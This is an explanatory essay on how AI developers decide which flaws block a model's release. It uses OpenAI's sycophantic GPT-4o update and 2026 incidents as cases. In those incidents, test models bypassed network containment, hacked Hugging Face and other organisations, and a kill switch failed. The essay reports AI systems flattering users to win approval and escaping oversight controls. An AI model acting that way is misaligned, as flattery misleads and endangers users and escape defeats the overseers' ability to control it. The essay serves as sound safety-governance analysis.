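Governments have rarely withdrawn a model, so developers mostly decide for themselves which flaws are release-blocking, that is, which flaws they must fix or contain before releasing a model or keeping it in service. OpenAI decided badly in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days.

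### How the flattery got through

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

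Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use prepared questions rather than live users, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mainly tracked progress, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

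Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

A bigger A/B test would probably have made the mistake more likely. Users tend to like flattery in the short term, so the trial favoured the same behaviour that the new training signal had encouraged. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they had no failure rate or severity level to report, so a triage system that accepts only confirmed failures would have dropped their complaint.

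Even in hindsight, it's hard to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about an update that turned out fine. Without that number, nobody can tell how many good releases OpenAI would have blocked if it had always obeyed its testers.

### Four days from launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

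OpenAI didn't need to understand the flaw to fix it quickly, because it could restore the older model. But a rollback also brings back any flaws the update had fixed, so it works best when the previous version is clearly better overall.

OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a second account, on 2 May, it announced changes to its release rules. It would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some updates before launch.

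OpenAI's later rules list the problems that can block a launch but don't set limits for them. Every language model sometimes makes things up, so reviewers can't block a launch over every hallucination and still have to decide how much is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in the same month as the failed update, leaves a similar gap for more dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

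### Reviews before release

By 2026 a model could do serious damage before anyone had decided to release it. In July, OpenAI models under test bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. These responders closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests, and within days the models had found another way out. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

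OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first response, which included pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. A new rule reverses the usual burden of proof in triage by giving staff 30 minutes to show that a top-priority monitoring alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

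By November OpenAI had a review for each step towards the public, which it set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains, a model passes through three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring |
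| Release | The public and customers | The model's own training, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release. Staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before the public release, reviewers also look again at the alerts the model set off during staff use.

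OpenAI wants these decisions to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For GPT-4o, a safety case might have included the claim that the update wouldn't encourage users' harmful beliefs. Anyone checking that claim would have found no evidence for it, a gap that a list of passed tests didn't reveal. This helps only if someone thinks to include the claim. Safety cases were still a goal in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star".

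### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

A research model that was supposed to be offline triggered the second pause. On 20 September, while working on a search task, it used a gap in the network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. The harm seems to have been small, but this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls in August. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements had not been enough.

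The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was in the top category, the run continued about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

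OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. It investigated the cause, added blocks in two independent layers of its network, and restarted on 1 October. It planned to train a replacement for the model involved. A central control can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch.

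The first condition for resuming training required a particular result, but the second required only more red-teaming. A team can do that whatever it finds, so the condition left open which findings would have prolonged the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* later reported that the company's red-teaming agents had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. When red-teaming is this powerful, a developer needs to decide in advance which findings would keep training stopped.

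In August, by contrast, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). TechSpot reports that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### Releasing with known flaws

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 knowing about the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had found, which it disclosed in the model card. In June it defended the release by saying that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

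The first reason is about severity and could justify a release if the severity grading is sound. The second shows only that it is impractical to block a release for every known jailbreak, which is as true of a dangerous model as of a safe one.

OpenAI gave a third kind of reason in response to GPT-5.6's worse self-harm score, saying that trials with real users had not shown the same worsening. That is a claim about how well the test predicts ordinary use, but user trials can mislead too, as GPT-4o's did.

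### Rule 1: no open flaw above a set severity

This rule suits a large backlog because most of the flaws in it don't stop a release. A developer with 400 open flaws, four of them critical, has to fix or contain only those four. This is still difficult because an automated attacker keeps finding more.

If critical flaws turn up at random times but a steady average rate, and the team works on all of them at once, the chance that none is open on a given day is:

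share of days with no critical flaw open = e^(−days to fix one ÷ days between discoveries)

| | Days between discoveries | Days to fix or contain | Days with none open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 5 | 10 | 14% |
| Searches a tenth as fast | 50 | 10 | 82% |
| Contains flaws ten times as fast | 5 | 1 | 82% |

The original team could release its model on about one day in seven. It could raise that to more than four days in five by containing flaws faster, which protects users, or by searching less, which leaves them exposed to undiscovered flaws. Both changes count equally under the rule. The team could also wait for a day when the rule allows release, although another critical flaw would probably turn up within the week.

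The other easy way to game the rule is to lower the severity grades. Even when graders are honest, the choice of grader can matter. If the top two severity levels had blocked a release in Garrity's comparison, using the maintainers' grades instead of Claude's would have cut the number of blocking flaws by more than 40 per cent.

GPT-4o would have passed this rule, because nobody had recorded its sycophancy as a flaw.

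### Rule 2: an estimated failure rate below a limit

A limit on the failure rate reflects how often flaws affect people. A model with thousands of obscure flaws may pass, as it should if their failures are mild, while a model with one common flaw can fail. But for a popular chatbot, even a very low rate means many failures.

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 200,000 conversations and has 500 million conversations a day. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so that would be one conversation a day for each of them.

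failures per day = 500,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2,500

A trial of 100,000 conversations would have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of these failures. The developer could easily see none in the trial and then cause 2,500 on the first full day.

Whether 2,500 is acceptable depends on what happens in those conversations.

| What the model does | Effect of 2,500 cases a day | Reasonable decision |
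|---|---|---|
| Makes a rude joke | Some annoyed users | Release, and fix it in a later update |
| Gives a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine | 25 people a day at risk, if 1% follow the advice | Block until contained |
| Sends a user's private files to a stranger | 2,500 leaks that nobody can undo | Block, or make the model ask before sending |
| Gives working instructions for a weapon | Possibly one attack that harms thousands | Block; even one case may be too many |

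If one in a million people who received the weapon instructions was able and willing to use them, then at 2,500 cases a day the instructions would reach such a person about every 400 days. The risk may be higher than this, because someone trying to build a weapon can search for a prompt that works and reuse it. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to that person's chance of success.

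A developer might therefore limit rude jokes to one in 200,000 conversations and weapon instructions to one in 500 million, or about one a day. By the rule of three, being 95 per cent confident of meeting these limits would require 600,000 test conversations without a failure for the first and 1.5 billion for the second. Forecasts from smaller tests can help only if the test prompts resemble real use. For the worst failures, developers usually need other evidence, such as results from separate attacks on the safeguards.

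Even the first limit is hard to check. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would raise 6,000 false alarms in 600,000, and reading those at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

A developer can also easily lower the estimate without changing the model. If 1,000 difficult test conversations produce 50 failures, the rate is 5 per cent. Adding 9,000 easy ones with no failures cuts it to 0.5 per cent. The developer could also count failures per message instead of per conversation, use a more lenient judge, or stop searching in the areas where the attacker succeeds most often. With GPT-4o, a judge that didn't check for sycophancy would have reported no sycophantic failures.

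### Rule 3: no worse than the previous model

This rule is the easiest to meet with a large backlog, because it lets every flaw in the old model stay in the new one and never requires the backlog to shrink. It makes some sense when the new model replaces the old one, since delaying the release would leave users with the same flaws.

OpenAI came close to applying this rule to GPT-4o. Its A/B tests can include side-by-side comparisons between versions, and the signals from users favoured the update. The value of a comparison with the previous model therefore depends on what it measures.

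A rule that blocked a release whenever any test showed a decline would block almost every release. If a developer ran 100 independent tests and each had a 5 per cent chance of showing a decline where there was none, a model as safe as its predecessor would fail at least one test 99 per cent of the time. The developer therefore has to allow some margin, but if each release could have a failure rate 5 per cent higher than the last, the rate could rise by 63 per cent over ten releases.

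A developer could also get around the rule by choosing a weaker predecessor for the comparison. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 would fail against the June update but pass against the original GPT-5.5 Instant. Or the developer could replay old attacks on the new model and never look for new ones, as Mitra's results for Gemma show.

Even an honest comparison of failure rates can miss a rise in danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model like that may fail no more often than a weaker predecessor, but each failure can do much more damage.

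### Making the rules harder to game

A sensible developer would use all three rules: a severity limit for failures that could be catastrophic, rate limits for common harms, and a comparison with the best earlier version for everything else. That closes some of the loopholes, but searching less would still make all three easier to pass. The developer therefore needs to set the amount of searching before testing starts, for example a minimum number of attempts for both a frozen attacker and a newer one. If the team runs out of time, the model should count as untested rather than passed.

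Many developers have already made a related promise about dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities. Developers could use the same policies to commit to a minimum search for flaws.

Outsiders can also do some of the searching for flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If the assessors choose their own tests, OpenAI can't keep their count of flaws low by searching less itself. The assessors could also grade the severity of flaws before learning which grades would delay a launch.

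Staff also need a way to object, since the best warning about GPT-4o came from people whose concerns didn't fit any test. Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. If employees could similarly nominate a flaw as a reason to block a release, someone would have to answer the objection before launch.
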